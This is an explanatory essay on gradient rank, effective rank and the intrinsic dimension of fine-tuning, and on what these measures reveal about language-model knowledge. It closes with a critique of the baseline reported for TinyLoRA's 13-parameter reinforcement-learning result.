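# Low-dimensional structure in gradients and what it reveals about model knowledge

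## What rank, effective rank and intrinsic dimension measure

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Large models do this with billions of adjustable numbers, yet researchers can adapt some of them to a new task by adjusting a few hundred numbers. The gradients used in training often concentrate in a few independent directions, and the vectors inside a model fill only part of the space available to them. If a model needs only a small change to do a task, one might infer that it already knew most of the task, and if a question requires change in many directions, that the model lacks something. Whether these inferences hold depends on which quantity the experimenter measured and on what "knew" means. The literature uses the same few words (rank, dimension, low-rank) for quantities that can vary independently.

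### Parameters, gradients and fine-tuning

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model represents each token by a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

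A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and most of them sit in matrices that multiply hidden states. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient for a given text points in the direction of parameter change that increases this loss fastest, and its size is the rate of that increase. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient from the output layer backwards, and the training algorithm then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

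Pre-training runs this procedure on a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes a lot of compute and memory. A common substitute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is square with 4,096 rows, and B and A share an inner width of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

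### Counting the directions in a matrix

A matrix can stretch vectors by different amounts in different directions. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions. The stretching factors along these directions are the singular values, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the spectrum. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the number of independent directions in the matrix's output.

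Rank has an exact mathematical definition, but computing it requires choosing a cutoff below which values count as zero, because rounding errors leave tiny values where there should be zeros. In *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for predicting wrong answers from gradients, lowering the cutoff from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the computed rank from 269 to 299.

In 2007 Roy and Vetterli proposed a smooth alternative to rank in *The Effective Rank*. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares (minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm). The entropy is zero when one direction has the entire sum and largest when all directions have equal shares. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, equals the rank only when the nonzero singular values are equal,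 and does not change when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a 4 × 4 correlation matrix governed by one number. When that number is 0, rank and effective rank are both 4. At 0.9 the rank is still 4, but their formula gives an effective rank of about 1.5, because one direction now has nearly all of the sum.

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Squaring makes it much less sensitive to small values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. It measures size as well as spread, so doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its nuclear norm but does not change its effective or stable rank. Dividing the nuclear norm by the largest singular value removes the effect of size and gives the nuclear rank.

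For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of the shares is 1.75 times the natural logarithm of 2, so the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, about 3.36. The squares of the singular values add up to 22, and the largest is 16, so the stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375. By comparison, a matrix with singular values 3, 3, 0 and 0 has an effective rank of 2 and a stable rank of 2.

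| Measure | Computation | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | Spectrum 3, 3, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | count of nonzero values | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the shares | 3.36 | 2 |
| Nuclear rank | sum ÷ largest | 2 | 2 |
| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest square | 1.375 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | sum | 8 | 6 |

The first matrix has a higher rank and effective rank than the second but a lower stable rank, and their nuclear ranks are the same. The values in each column follow a general order described by Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, in which stable rank never exceeds nuclear rank, nuclear rank never exceeds effective rank, and effective rank never exceeds rank. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) adds that the various effective ranks equal the true rank when all nonzero singular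 values are equal, and differ from it when the values are uneven. The singular values of real networks are almost always uneven.

These measures also depend on the matrix used to compute them. Some researchers use a matrix of data, while others use its covariance, whose singular values are the squares of the originals up to a constant. For the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, the squared values are 16, 4, 1, 1, and the effective rank drops from 3.36 to about 2.28 even though the data are the same. The same name can also refer to different formulas. Wang and colleagues define "stable rank" with plain singular values for one loss and squared ones for another. A reported rise or fall in "dimension" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the formula and the matrix.

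### Why the rank of a gradient depends on the number of tokens

A model layer with weight matrix W processes n tokens. For each token t, the layer takes an input row vector xₜ and outputs zₜ = xₜW. Backpropagation then computes the token's error signal δₜ, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of zₜ.

The entry of W in row a and column b multiplies the a-th entry of xₜ and adds the product to the b-th entry of zₜ. Raising that weight by a tiny amount ε therefore changes the b-th output by ε times xₜ,a, and through it changes the loss by ε times xₜ,a times δₜ,b. The weight serves all tokens, so the effects add up:

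∂L/∂W (row a, column b) = Σₜ xₜ,a δₜ,b

or, for the matrix as a whole,

G = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ.

Each term is a column multiplied by a row. Every row of the resulting matrix is a multiple of δₜ, so the term has rank one, or rank zero if the input or the error signal is zero. A sum of n such terms has rank at most n. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove this for a single prompt in *Backward Lens*. *DAGER* (2024), a study of how private text leaks from shared gradients, uses the same bound for the query, key and value matrices of the attention block, and for whole batches, where n is the number of non-padding tokens in the batch.

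In a model whose weight matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, a twelve-token question yields gradients of rank twelve at most. This limit follows from arithmetic and would also hold for a network with random weights, so the low rank is not evidence of structure the model has learned.

The gradient from a single token has rank one (unless it vanishes), so its effective rank and stable rank are also one, whatever the model knows. The model's knowledge affects the gradient's size instead. At the output, the error signal for the correct token equals the model's probability for that token minus one, so it is −0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and −0.99 when the probability is 0.01.

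Katz and colleagues checked the bound on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B by computing one gradient for each of 100 prompts from a dataset of factual statements. The training targets contradicted the facts, such as "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". In every layer but the last, the rank of the MLP gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time, and occasionally fell short by one or two. In the last layer the rank was always one, because the loss covered only the prediction at the final token and no attention follows the last MLP block to carry the error to other positions. If they had put a loss on every position, as pre-training does, the last layer's gradient could have had a rank as high as the number of tokens, with the same text and model.

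The spectrum of a gradient can still be informative. When there are many tokens, their error signals can differ greatly in size, which affects effective and stable rank but leaves plain rank at n. Katz and colleagues found that most tokens in a prompt had error signals close to zero. The large ones came mainly from the final token and, in early layers, from the tokens naming the subject. A model's knowledge could plausibly influence that pattern, but the token bound doesn't settle whether it does so in a usable way, so that has to be tested empirically.

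### Three objects that share a vocabulary

The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is the smallest number of trainable parameters that can reach a chosen score when a fixed map spreads them over the model's full set of parameters. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) write the model's parameters as the pre-trained values plus P(v), where v is a list of d numbers and P is a random map from those numbers to all the parameters. Training adjusts only v, starting from zero, which gives the pre-trained model. Their standard is 90% of the score that full fine-tuning reaches, so if full fine-tuning gets 85% accuracy, training v must get 76.5%. They try many values of d and call the smallest one that meets this standard d90. It is an upper bound on the true figure, since another map might succeed with fewer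 numbers, and it depends on the model, the task and the standard.

*A gradient.* The rank of a gradient describes one weight matrix, one piece of text and one loss, at one moment in training.

For a set of representations, the hidden states of many tokens form the rows of a matrix, and the matrix's rank or effective rank describes how many directions those vectors occupy. Neither can exceed the number of tokens or the width of the model. The hidden states of one ten-token question therefore span at most ten dimensions, while the last-token states of ten thousand questions can span many more.

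Inferring one of these measures from another is usually invalid. Suppose d is 1, so that fine-tuning adjusts a single number. With a dense random map, changing that number changes every parameter, and the change to each weight matrix is a multiple of a random matrix, which will almost certainly have full rank. A one-dimensional change can thus have a rank in the thousands. Conversely, a rank-one LoRA update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers.

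The rank of a gradient is also a poor guide to the change that a task requires. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and a thousand gradients of rank one can add up to a change of rank one thousand. Conversely, a long document can give a gradient of rank 500 for a task that the model already does almost perfectly. Optimisers such as Adam also alter the gradient's rank, as Katz and colleagues point out, because they rescale its entries before applying it.

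The one link between gradients and representations is that a layer's gradient lies within the space spanned by the layer's inputs. This follows from the formula for G, and Wang and colleagues build their method on it. The gradient's rank therefore cannot exceed the rank of those inputs on the same text, but it can be lower. In the last-layer case above, inputs occupying many directions produced a gradient of rank one.

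A weight matrix can differ in effective rank from the vectors it acts on. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found little correlation between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and that of the final-layer hidden states it multiplies.

### Three senses in which a model "knows" something

Like "rank", the word "knows" is ambiguous. In its plainest use, it means that the model answers correctly now. A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so Wang and colleagues sample several responses to each question and call it answerable if enough of them are right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model knows that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club only if it can name the club given the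 band and the band given the club, in two phrasings each, and gets each of the four questions right more than half the time.

In a looser sense, a model knows something if it needs only a little training to answer correctly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits an ability already latent in the model from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The two can start from identical scores, so a test of present behaviour cannot separate them, but what happens during training might. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Intrinsic dimension seems best suited to capture this sense of knowing.

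In the loosest sense, a model knows a fact if it stores it at all. Calderon and colleagues test for storage by giving the model the Wikipedia passage containing a fact, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and asking it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. They count the fact as encoded if the model succeeds more than half the time in either form. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Yet without intermediate reasoning, they could not recall 25–33% of the facts across the four ordinary questions. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

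In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge stored inside the model. They pair correct answers to a question with plausible incorrect ones, and measure knowledge of the fact as the fraction of pairs in which a given scoring method scores the correct answer higher. The scores may come from the model's own output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, the probe ranked answers better than every output-based method, by an average relative margin of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above all the wrong candidates even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Ranking is easier than recall, because the probe only has to score the right answer above the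 wrong ones on the list, but the result still makes it hard to treat a failure to answer as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

The three senses do not form a strict hierarchy. A model can answer correctly by inferring a fact from others without having stored it, and it can store a fact that no prompt tried so far has elicited. This matters for experiments on "knowledge gaps", which usually identify a gap by repeated wrong answers. By Calderon and colleagues' figures, facts that the strongest models store but cannot directly recall are several times as common as facts they do not store. A detector trained on wrong answers from such models would therefore learn mostly to detect failures to recall stored facts.

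### What a reliable indicator must do

To indicate knowledge, a measure must distinguish material the model knows from material it doesn't, under a stated definition of "known", when text length, training objective and training settings are the same for both.

Question length is the most obvious reason that gradient rank could seem to detect ignorance when it doesn't. Obscure names tend to split into more tokens than famous ones, so the questions a model fails may be longer, in which case the token bound will raise the rank of their gradients regardless of what the model knows. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of length on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly even when given supporting documents. Input length had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the hidden states and 0.36 with the stable rank of the gradient. Taking a ratio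 of the two kinds of rank reduced the correlation to 0.18. Because the model answered all of these questions wrongly, differences between right and wrong answers cannot explain the correlations.

A gradient depends on the loss used to compute it. For the same question, the gradient differs depending on whether the loss rewards the correct answer, the model's own answer, or a more certain prediction of the next token. It also changes if the loss scores only the final token instead of all of them. A difference in gradients between two groups of texts can therefore tell us about the model's knowledge only if we used the same loss for both groups.

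Differences in training settings and model size can both make comparisons between models misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size (the number of examples per training step) and weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) strongly influence the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, and they advise comparing such measures only between models trained under matched settings. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found that the effective rank of a model's internal activations, as a share of their width, is lower in larger models. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models encode more facts, so treating a low share as a sign of missing knowledge would wrongly suggest that larger models know less.

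A fair test of the measure within one model would pair questions of equal token length and similar form, one that the model knows and one that it doesn't, compute the same loss on both, and count how often the measure is higher for the unknown one. The usual summary is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The measure should also outperform baselines such as the loss or the size of the gradient, which already respond to unfamiliar text and take no more compute. Passing the test would show only that the measure detects what the model knows in the sense used to label the questions. A measure that identifies wrong answers may still be unable to distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but can't reach.

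## Fine-tuning RoBERTa with a few hundred parameters

RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook released in 2019. It is pre-trained to fill in missing words in text, and researchers then usually fine-tune it to classify sentences. In 2020 Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version, which has about 355 million parameters, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. They reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning by adjusting only 207 numbers. They concluded that pre-training greatly reduces how many numbers need adjusting to learn a later task. They took their method of counting these numbers from an earlier study of much smaller networks trained from random weights.

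### Counting the constraints on a solution

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduces intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. The problem is to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. There are infinitely many solutions, because raising one number in a group and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. With ten conditions, the solutions form a flat surface of 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the difference between 1,000 and 990, which is 10.

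A random search can find this number even when the conditions are unknown. It starts at a random point and considers only the points reachable by combining d random directions. With nine directions, the search almost surely fails because there are ten equations and only nine unknowns, but with ten it almost surely succeeds.

Nobody can write down the equivalent conditions for a neural network, so Li and colleagues ran the search with larger and larger d. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters reached 90% of the full score at a d of about 750. A convolutional network, whose design exploits the local structure of images, needed about 290. When they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the convolutional network needed 1,400, while the fully connected network still needed about 750. The measure depends on both the task and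 how well the network suits it.

These networks had no pre-training, so a parameter count in the hundreds is not by itself evidence of prior knowledge. That evidence has to come from comparisons, for instance of the same language model at different stages of pre-training.

Li and colleagues chose the 90% standard because the dimension needed to exactly match the full score varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of parameters. Later theory suggests that some tolerance is unavoidable. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under that strict definition, the intrinsic dimension of any bounded set of solutions equals the total number of parameters, however simple the task.

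### The procedure for a pre-trained model

To find d90, Aghajanyan and colleagues run the same search from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones, with 90% of the full fine-tuning score as the threshold. They freeze the model and add a randomly initialized classification head, the small final layer that turns hidden states into a class prediction. The random map covers the head too, so only d numbers are trainable. At each training step, they add the mapped change to the frozen weights, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the map to update the d numbers.

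They trained each of four models on each of two tasks at 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates (step sizes) at each value.

Storing the map as a table would take 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large with a d of 1,000, because the table needs one entry for every pair of a trainable number and a model parameter. The Fastfood transform replaces the table with a few fast operations. It flips the signs of the d numbers at random and mixes them with a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones that makes every output a signed sum of all the inputs. It then shuffles the results, multiplies each by a random draw from a normal distribution, and mixes them again. Each pass produces d outputs, so the transform repeats the process with new random draws and joins the outputs until it has a change for every model parameter. The random choices stay fixed during training, so a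 single seed is enough to regenerate them.

The plain version ignores the model's division into layers. In the layer-aware version, each of the m layers gets a trainable multiplier λᵢ, and these multipliers account for m of the d numbers. The change to layer i is λᵢ times that layer's part of the mapped list, so training can strengthen the change in layers that matter to the task and weaken it elsewhere.

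The two tasks were MRPC, with about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP, with about 363,000 pairs of questions. In both, the model decides whether the two texts in a pair mean the same thing.

| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
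| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

### The fall of d90 during pre-training

The best evidence that pre-training lowers these counts comes from measuring a single model repeatedly as it trained. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its layer-aware d90 on six classification tasks every 10,000 steps. The d90 fell steadily, although the model never saw the tasks during pre-training. It was lower throughout for easier tasks, such as telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, than for ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to make language models fail.

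Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found a similar effect in small image networks. They trained the whole network for 4, 8 or 16 steps, then restricted training to random directions. With more initial training, they needed fewer directions to reach high accuracies. They explain that a random subspace is more likely to hit the region of good solutions when that region covers more of the sphere of directions around the starting point. Initial training moves the starting point closer to the region, so the region covers more of the sphere.

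They also found that the required dimension rises with the accuracy demanded, which strengthens the RoBERTa result. The threshold for d90 is 90% of each checkpoint's own full score, and later checkpoints tended to score higher. The later checkpoints therefore had to reach a higher score, but they still needed fewer trainable parameters.

However, d90 reflects more than the distance to a solution. According to *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026), the required dimension also depends on how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and on whether the path to the solution runs along steep or flat directions. Two problems with the same curvature and distance can therefore need different dimensions. A fall in d90 may mean that pre-training brought the model nearer to solving the task, or that it made the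 surrounding loss landscape easier to search.

The threshold of 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy is also easier to reach than it sounds. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" is right 68% of the time. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the threshold is 81%, and training the 207 parameters has to achieve only 13 of the 22 points that full fine-tuning gains over always answering "yes". If full fine-tuning scores 85%, it has to achieve half of the gain. On MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%, it has to achieve nearly nine-tenths. Setting the threshold at 90% of the improvement over always choosing the most common class would make the tasks more comparable, and would probably increase the number of parameters needed for MRPC.

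When full fine-tuning on MRPC scores between 68% and about 75.5%, as it can for a weak model, always giving the same answer is enough to reach 90% of that score. This would make d90 spuriously low at early checkpoints, so it can't explain the reported decline, but it does make individual values less trustworthy. Aghajanyan and colleagues excluded checkpoints that they could not fine-tune to beat the majority-class baseline, or on which the restricted training did not converge. d90 is therefore undefined where the model does worst, which is where a measure of missing knowledge would be most useful.

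### Larger models and higher scores

Across eight families of pre-trained models, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that models with more parameters tend to have a lower d90 on MRPC, and they report the same trend on other datasets. They lacked the resources to run a controlled experiment by training one design at many sizes on the same text. Existing models of different sizes also differ in training data, objective and length of training, which also affect d90. In the layer-aware figures above, RoBERTa-Base needs fewer numbers than BERT-Large on both tasks, though it is about a third of the size. Even within one family, the result can depend on the map. On MRPC, BERT-Large needs fewer numbers than BERT-Base with the layer-aware map but more with the plain one.

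Networks without pre-training show no such trend. Li and colleagues measured 20 fully connected networks on MNIST. Their parameter counts varied by a factor of 24, but their intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. If size does lower d90 in language models, it seems to do so through what larger models gain from pre-training.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of the same model in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using the same problems with solutions written in 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations and short computer programs. They used LoRA instead of a random map and looked for the smallest number of trained parameters that reached a set accuracy on the training problems. When the solutions were explanations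 by a larger Gemma model, the 4-billion model needed 2.05 million parameters and the 1-billion model needed 7.34 million. When the solutions were programs that an interpreter then ran, the larger model needed more parameters than the smaller one, 1.49 million compared with 1.03 million. The comparison is uneven, because the larger model had to reach 63% accuracy and the smaller one 24.3%, and it neither confirms nor refutes the trend of 2020.

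Prasad and colleagues offer better evidence that low dimension goes with good performance on new examples. The 2020 evidence came from the checkpoints of one pre-training run, in which a lower d90 went with higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test scores. More pre-training could have caused both. Prasad and colleagues held the model fixed and used the same score threshold for all 14 styles, since 90% of each style's own best score would have set a different target for each. The rank correlation between low dimension and accuracy on new problems was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller. A measure that takes much less compute, the improbability of the solutions under the model before any fine-tuning, reached 0.82 and 0.63, so searching for the dimension added a modest amount of predictive power.

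Aghajanyan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on m training examples by at most a constant times √(d/m). This bound does not depend on the model's total number of parameters. For RoBERTa-Large, √(d/m) is about 0.24 on MRPC and 0.05 on QQP, but the constant is unspecified. They point out that the bound applies only to models trained through the d numbers, not to ordinary fine-tuning.

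### Is d90 a description length?

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d90 as the description length of a task given the pre-trained model. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have RoBERTa-Large. The sender can pass on the ability to do MRPC by transmitting a random seed and 207 numbers, which take less than a kilobyte at four bytes each. On this view, pre-training gives language tasks short descriptions, and a better model needs fewer bits for the average task. If that is right, d90 measures how much information about a task the model still lacks.

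The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which counts more than just the parameters. In its two-part form, the sender transmits a model and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the training labels exactly, including corrections wherever the model is wrong. The best description has the smallest total length.

At 32 bits each, the 207 numbers for MRPC take 6,624 bits. Listing the yes-or-no labels directly takes only about 3,700 bits, so at that precision the description is longer than the data, even before any corrections. The numbers may not need 32 bits, but they would have to take fewer than 18 bits each to be shorter than the labels. On QQP, 774 numbers take about 25,000 bits, against as many as 363,000 for the labels, which leaves plenty of room for compression. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes, the choice of precision affects the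 trade-off between the two parts of the code, so a parameter count alone does not determine a description length.

The number of dimensions can greatly overstate how much information a network has to learn. Random labels are a useful test because their information content is known. Li and colleagues gave 50,000 MNIST images random labels and found that a network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise them to the 90% standard. That is 3.8 numbers per label, or about 122 bits if each number takes 32 bits. A random choice among ten digits contains only 3.3 bits, and no code can do appreciably better on average, so a plain list of the labels would be about 37 times shorter than the list of 190,000 numbers.

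The gap is smaller for real labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) converted the convolutional network's 290 dimensions into 9,280 bits, not including corrections, and compared this with prequential coding. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver train identical models on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next batch, so the sender never transmits weights. This method took about 4,100 bits for all the MNIST labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it took 45,300 bits, compared with 92,800 for the converted dimensions.

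Li and colleagues claimed only that d gives an upper bound on description length, which holds if one fixes the precision and adds the bits needed for corrections. Treating d90 as the description length itself is harder to defend. Donoway and colleagues, who count bits directly with excess description length, call the relation between parameter count and effective complexity in fine-tuning unclear. Comparing d90 values can still be informative if the bound is about equally loose for both, which is more plausible for two checkpoints of one model than for two unrelated tasks.

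### Other maps and other tasks

The true requirement may be well below 207 parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected this because they tried only one kind of random map, and a later method, TinyLoRA, improves mathematical reasoning by training 13 parameters. Training can also fail to find a solution that exists within the chosen directions, which makes the measured number too high.

But the smallest d over all possible maps would be useless as a measure, because the map could contain the whole solution. Once the model has been fine-tuned, a map can follow the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and a single number, the distance along that line, recovers the full score. Larsen and colleagues built subspaces from the steps of an earlier full training run, and *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) looks for task-specific subspaces in language models. Such subspaces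 can be much smaller than random ones, but d doesn't count the information about the task that is already in the map.

*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) proves that, for some inputs, Fastfood does not preserve lengths as reliably as a good random projection should. The upper bounds still hold, because a run that reaches the target performance with 207 parameters shows that 207 are enough, even if the projection is flawed. But the flaw makes it less certain that a failed run needed more parameters.

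*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different reason why random directions work. If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, its effect on each example depends on how similar that example's gradient is to the gradients of the training examples. Random projections approximately preserve these similarities, so training a few projected parameters has nearly the same effect as training all the parameters. The required dimension then depends mainly on how accurately the projection must preserve the similarities. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, and it need not equal the amount of information missing from the model. With RoBERTa-Base and small training sets, only 8 of 14 tasks consistently behaved this way, and only when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. Aghajanyan and colleagues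 added a new classification head instead of using such a prompt.

The main revision since 2020 is that the low intrinsic dimensions reported that year hold for classification but not for fine-tuning in general. Schioppa devised projections that use less memory, which let him search far beyond the 500,000 dimensions at which an earlier study of text generation had stopped. On a summarisation task, the intrinsic dimension approached the model's full number of parameters. One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit per example, while a reference summary contains many words that the model could not have predicted.

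Arithmetic experiments by Prasad and colleagues show that writing doesn't always require so many parameters. When the solutions were written as programs, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma reached the threshold with 1.49 million trained parameters. With bare answers to the same problems, it needed 5.2 billion, the top of the range they tried. That is more than the model contains, because full-rank LoRA trains two large matrices for each one it adapts. When they replaced half of the short worked solutions with incorrect ones, the requirement rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion. The model's prior knowledge of arithmetic was the same in every case, so the differences came from the text it had to learn to produce.

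## Improving mathematical reasoning with 13 trained parameters

In the Gemma experiments, the smallest update that met the required score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems had about a million parameters, and the training text was always a written solution. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports a much higher score on the same problems after training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes in total. The reported score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters, rose from 76% to 91%. Instead of written solutions, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and the training algorithm rewards those that end in the right answer.

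How much the 13 numbers improved the model is uncertain, because other measurements put the untrained model's score well above 76%.

### How TinyLoRA builds an update

Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink this far, because its two thin matrices are as long as the weight matrix is wide. Even at an inner width of one, it trains about 3 million numbers in Llama 3 8B. An earlier variant, LoRA-XS, gets below this limit by reusing the frozen matrix's own singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ contains the singular values. LoRA-XS keeps the r largest singular values with their directions and trains only a small r × r matrix R:

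W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

If W acts on a column vector, Vᵀ measures how much of that vector lies along the r input directions that W stretches most. R mixes those r amounts, and UΣ sends the result out along the matching output directions. R contains r² numbers, so LoRA-XS must train at least one number per weight matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, replaces R with a weighted sum of random matrices that never change:

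R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ. In the main experiments r is 2, so each P is a random 2 × 2 matrix and the change to each weight matrix has a rank of at most two. Several weight matrices can share the same v. If all 196 share it, the update has u trainable numbers, which can be as few as one. If each group of about 15 matrices shares a single number, the update has 13 trainable numbers.

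The random map used to measure d90 spreads changes over all of a model's weights, while TinyLoRA confines them to directions in which each matrix already acts strongly. Morris and colleagues found that raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little and that larger values hurt. TinyLoRA's map contains information about the pre-trained model but none about arithmetic, so it cannot already contain the solution, whereas a map built from an earlier training run can. Morris and colleagues did pick the best of seven learning rates for each update size, but this adds less than three bits of information.

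### Rewards compared with written solutions

The model was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each GSM8K problem, the model writes four solutions, and each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes each solution's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only one solution is right, it gets a weight of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. GRPO then makes the tokens of positively weighted solutions more probable and those of negatively weighted solutions less probable. When all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

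Supervised fine-tuning instead raises the probability of every token in a given solution. Morris and colleagues tried both methods on the same model with the same small adapters. From the stated baseline of 76%, reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters, and the researchers estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

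### The untrained model's score

In a table of results on six mathematics tests, the paper gives a second GSM8K score for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 88.2%. With 13 trained parameters the model scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Full reinforcement learning, which updates every weight, gets 91.7%, so GSM8K had almost no room for more improvement. The adapters in this table were trained on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, but the choice of training problems can't affect the untrained model's score.

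The 88.2% probably belongs to a different model. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to ten open models. That paper lists the same six scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, which has only been pre-trained. The Instruct version has had further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table therefore seems to compare tiny adapters on the Instruct model with the base model before and after reinforcement learning, unless the adapters also started from the base model and the label is wrong.

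The 76% baseline remains unexplained. It equals the score in the same table for the untrained 3-billion-parameter Instruct model, which may be a coincidence. An unsuitable prompt, or a checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, could also have lowered the baseline. If so, part of the reported gain came from learning how to present an answer.

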